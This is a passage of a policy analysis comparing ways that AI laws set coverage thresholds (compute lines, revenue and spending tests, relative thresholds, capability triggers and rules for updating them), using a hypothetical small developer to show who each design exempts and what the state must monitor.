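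These options can treat the same developer very differently. Suppose a hypothetical company, Smallco, has $20 million in annual revenue and has trained a general-purpose model with 3×10^25 FLOP. At late-2026 prices, the training run cost about $62 million, three times the company's revenue, so investors paid for most of it. Smallco spends a total of $150 million a year on AI. Its model is good at finding flaws in software. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the model performs about as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP 14 months earlier. The model is below the American threshold but above the European one, which applies if Smallco offers the model in Europe.

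### Tests of the developer

CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that a high compute threshold automatically exempts smaller developers because crossing it is expensive. A rule can also exempt them explicitly through an "entity test", a condition on the developer itself, such as its revenue or research spending. This exemption remains after the cost of crossing the compute threshold has fallen.

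In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that entity tests should largely replace thresholds on models. Their sample law, which has no compute threshold, would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a pill doesn't become riskier after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as whole firms because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Similarly, an AI system that hundreds of millions of people use needs continuous monitoring, and some risks, such as the theft of a secret training method, don't come from any particular model. The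 comparison with banks works less well for open-weight models. Once a developer has published the weights, they are more like the pill, because nothing the developer does internally can make the published copy safer or riskier.

An entity test also avoids most of the trouble with aggregation. A company's yearly spending includes its failed runs and synthetic data, so nobody has to decide which model they belong to. If the duties apply to everything a covered company does, they also apply to its smaller models, including the many that Anthropic says it trained with less than 10^26 operations. This makes it more plausible that the grave risks come from above the threshold.

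American legislators have so far combined money tests with a compute threshold. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws have no revenue test at this basic level.

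In July, the same representatives introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which drops the condition for its basic tier. The bill covers anyone above 10^26 operations and applies money tests only to its two higher tiers. One of its sponsors, Scott Franklin, called it "a targeted approach" that covers only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His description fits the higher tiers well, but the basic tier will cover more companies as training gets cheaper. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses training costs instead of revenue.

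The table shows what would happen to Smallco if each compute threshold fell to 10^25, assuming its revenue and spending had been the same for three years.

| Proposal | Compute line now | Money test | Smallco, if the line fell to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | None | More than $1 billion a year on AI development | Exempt |
| Great American AI Act draft | 10^26 | More than $50 million in revenue the year before | Exempt |
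| FRONTIER Act, basic duties | 10^26 | None | Covered |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | 10^26 | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Exempt |
| ARI's blueprint | 10^26 | At least $100 million on training in the past year | Possibly covered |

Smallco's revenue of $60 million over three years would meet the FRONTIER Act's revenue test, but its spending of $450 million is less than half the required amount. The act requires both, so Smallco would fall outside the higher tiers, as would a laboratory that spent $3 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing. If that laboratory spent the money quickly enough, Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample would cover it, and so would the either-or test in Anthropic's framework if the laboratory also had a model above 10^25.

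A developer might try to stay under a monetary threshold by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that bankruptcy, labour and banking law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms are near the frontier that such a split would be obvious. The American bills count affiliates' revenue to prevent the same kind of avoidance, so if a large corporation controlled Smallco, the corporation's revenue would count too.

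The more serious drawback is that an entity test misses Smallco even if its model is dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate once dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. They think strict limits on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in the Institute for Law & AI's comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, prefer a compute threshold combined with other measures. They argue that the special problems of advanced models come from the models themselves rather than from who makes them. They are right about where the danger of catastrophic harm comes from, but an entity test protects small developers' privacy much more reliably.

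Starting with a list of rich companies also reduces how much the state has to watch. A regulator can then count compute only at those companies, so it doesn't need cloud providers' records on everyone else. Governments can make such a list easily because they already collect information on everybody's income for tax, although this is itself an old and familiar kind of bulk collection.

### Thresholds that move with the frontier

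A relative threshold covers models trained with at least a set fraction, such as a tenth, of the compute used in the largest training run. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 operations, so the threshold would now be 5×10^25 and Smallco would be exempt. If somebody trained a model with 5×10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5×10^26 without officials having to change it.

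The main advantage of a threshold set relative to the largest training run is that the number of covered models stays roughly constant. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 14 to 16 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run from 2025 to 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold would keep rising. Unlike a fixed threshold, a relative one therefore keeps nearly everyone exempt over time.

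European law contains a version of this idea, based on capability instead of compute. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, points out that the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations can escape the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model is less capable than the leading ones. Smallco, whose model is about a year behind, would have a reasonable case. Maldonado wants Congress to require a similar moving definition, so that the law covers only the current frontier rather than every model above an old threshold.

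A relative threshold rises as the largest training run grows, but a model doesn't become safe because someone else has trained a bigger one. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, the largest run grows fivefold a year, and the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. A dangerous capability first appears in the largest run of its day. About ten months later, the largest run is four times as big, so the threshold is 0.4 of the original run. The capability now also takes only about 0.4 of the original compute, so any developer that can afford this can reproduce it without crossing the threshold. If the threshold were fixed at a tenth of the original run, developers could not do this for 27 months. The claim that dangerous capabilities require runs above the threshold therefore fails considerably sooner with a relative threshold than with a fixed one.

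A moving threshold also covers individual models only briefly. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a model that was once the world's largest drops out after 17 months, perhaps while millions of people are still using it. A legislature could keep each model covered for three years after it first qualified, which would raise the number covered at a time from 15 to about 45. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting models case by case, for instance when a model has fallen out of use or has been in use for months without adding to a particular risk. This is slower than an automatic cut-off, but it takes account of the model's use and risk.

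If the leading developer keeps the size of its largest run secret, other developers can't work out the threshold. The regulator could collect that figure in confidence and publish only the threshold, but then anyone could multiply it by ten to learn the size of the leader's run. Rounding the published threshold would help a little. A rich developer could also exempt its competitors, perhaps unintentionally, by raising the threshold with one enormous and wasteful run.

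### Tests of what the model can do

In July 2026 U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which would cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The bill has no threshold in operations or dollars. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would develop and periodically revise the evaluations that determine what counts as high performance. Its members would include officials from several agencies, people from AI companies and independent experts.

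A developer would have to register a covered model with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) before release, but could contest this requirement. At least 21 days before release, the developer would also have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model, including its weights. The NSA could then offer security advice, which the developer would be free to ignore. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that the bill doesn't require government approval before release or set out what happens if the NSA hasn't finished testing in time.

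If the tests are good, this design fixes the premise about danger better than any of the others. Smallco's model is good at finding software flaws, so the bill would probably cover it no matter how little compute was used to train it, and would continue to cover similar models as training became cheaper. Smallco would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access. After that, the minimum fine for withholding access is $100,000 a day, which would equal Smallco's annual revenue after 200 days.

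The bill would cover few developers while dangerous skills are rare, but it would cover many more, making the exemption less secure, once ordinary firms can build models with those skills. The phrase "could be modified" widens the bill's coverage further, because a harmless model might acquire a dangerous skill with some extra training.

Someone also has to test a model to know whether the law covers it. King & Spalding advise developers to be ready to document how they decided whether a model is covered. Because the bill has no lower limit on size, developers of small models might need to do this too. Most models would pass quickly, but someone would still have to examine each one to show that it is harmless.

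Developers might respond by testing less. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by dangerous properties gives companies a reason not to look for them, even though the public relies on those companies for most of what it knows about the risks. Warner's definition reduces the problem somewhat because it depends on what the model can do, not on what the developer has discovered. But Smallco could still skip the relevant test, release the model, and hope that NIST does not notice.

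NIST could check by testing released models, as any customer can. This would intrude very little, because it requires no records of who rents chips. But testing wouldn't find a model that a company keeps for its own use, and the duties in the U.S. Senate bill begin only when a provider is about to put a model on the market. ARI wants federal rules to cover internal use as well, because dangerous capabilities can appear there first. A regulator would then need some way to learn about models that nobody outside the company has seen.

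Capability is also a less objective criterion than a count of operations. Two competent evaluators can get different results from the same model, depending on how hard they try and what tools they give it. When officials don't publish their criteria, developers can't predict what the rule requires. In August 2026, Warner and four other Democratic senators made that complaint about the Trump administration's handling of new models, in a letter described in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight Of New Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026). Warner's bill would require written procedures and public notice of the board's meetings, but the board could discuss classified or commercially sensitive matters in private.

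Arnold and Bernardo, like Heim and Koessler, would use compute as a first filter and then test what the selected models can do. This would exempt most developers from the tests. A filter at 10^25 would select Smallco's model for testing, but one at 10^26 would not.

### Rules for moving the line

Arnold and Bernardo say that updating is perhaps the most important part of an AI law, because a threshold that isn't updated will predictably stop covering what the legislature intended. They note that the final text of SB 1047 provided for almost no updating beyond an inflation adjustment.

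| Law or proposal | Who can change the compute line | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Either | When technology changes |
| SB 53 | Legislature, after an agency's advice | Either | Yearly advice |
| Great American AI Act draft | Congress, after an agency's advice | Either | Yearly advice from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | Review at least every two years |
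| ARI's blueprint | Federal regulator | Either | Fixed cycle; the whole law expires after nine years unless Congress renews it |

Unusually, the FRONTIER Act lets an official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. This protects the exemption from pressure to lower the cutoff, since only Congress could extend the law to Smallco. The asymmetry also makes sense for privacy, because the state loses some information if an official raises a threshold by mistake, while a mistaken cut exposes people to surveillance they had no say in.

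But this limit conflicts with the act's instructions to the Under Secretary, who must set each threshold where it best covers the developers who pose catastrophic risk and excludes those who don't, taking account of better algorithms. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the Under Secretary can't lower one. If Smallco's model turned out to be dangerous, the Under Secretary would have to leave the threshold where it was and wait for Congress.

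A rule that allows changes in both directions can respond to danger, but it needs limits. Arnold and Bernardo identify three obstacles: companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that agencies will extend the law far beyond its purpose, and agencies may lack the expertise. They recommend regular reviews with notice and public comment, a competent and well-funded agency, and a clause stating how far updates may go. One of their sample clauses would allow extensions only to "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain" or to models that substantially increase a named risk. An agency could extend the law to Smallco under the second part, but only with evidence that its model substantially increases such a risk.

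*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses the major questions doctrine, under which American courts require a federal agency to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. An agency that used a vague power to extend a law from 20 companies to several thousand could well lose in court. A legislature could remove the doubt by capping the number of developers that an update may add, which would also guarantee that the exemption stayed broad.

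Good evidence for updating the threshold may be hard to get. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks before legislators commit to stricter rules. It lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. That choice also determines which companies give the state evidence. Those above the threshold will file frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports, while Smallco will file nothing. Officials will therefore know less about the developers they are thinking of adding than about those they already cover.

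They could rely on published test results, academic research and news of accidents, which need no new surveillance. ARI's expiry date would also help, because it would make Congress justify the whole law again. But that would happen only after nine years, and a claim about danger could become false in two or three.

### The designs against the premises

| Design | Nearly everyone is exempt | The grave risks are above the line | The state watches nobody below the line | All this lasts | Smallco |
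|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity test | Repaired | Partly: covers rich developers' smaller models, misses poorer developers | Eased, by starting from known rich companies | The exemption lasts; the claim about danger may not | Exempt |
| Relative threshold | Repaired | Made worse | Not repaired | The number covered stays steady; dangerous models drop out | Exempt |
| Capability trigger | True only while dangerous skills are rare | Repaired, if the tests are good | Not repaired: someone must examine harmless models | Tracks danger, but may cover many more developers | Probably covered |
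| Updating rule | Protected, if officials can only raise the line or face a cap | Repaired only if someone can lower the line in time | Not repaired | Repaired, if reviews are frequent and honest | Depends on who can lower the line |

A legislature can combine designs so that one covers developers another misses. It might put heavy duties on rich developers and add a capability trigger for the rare small company whose model proves dangerous. This would cover Smallco without covering every firm of its size.

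Wherever the threshold is set, the state cannot apply it without watching some people below it. Honest developers can report which side they are on, but to find a dishonest one, someone has to examine finances, computing records or models, most of which belong to people who have done nothing to attract attention. How much the examiners see depends on who keeps those records, for how long, and who may search them. A legislature has to settle those questions separately from the threshold.
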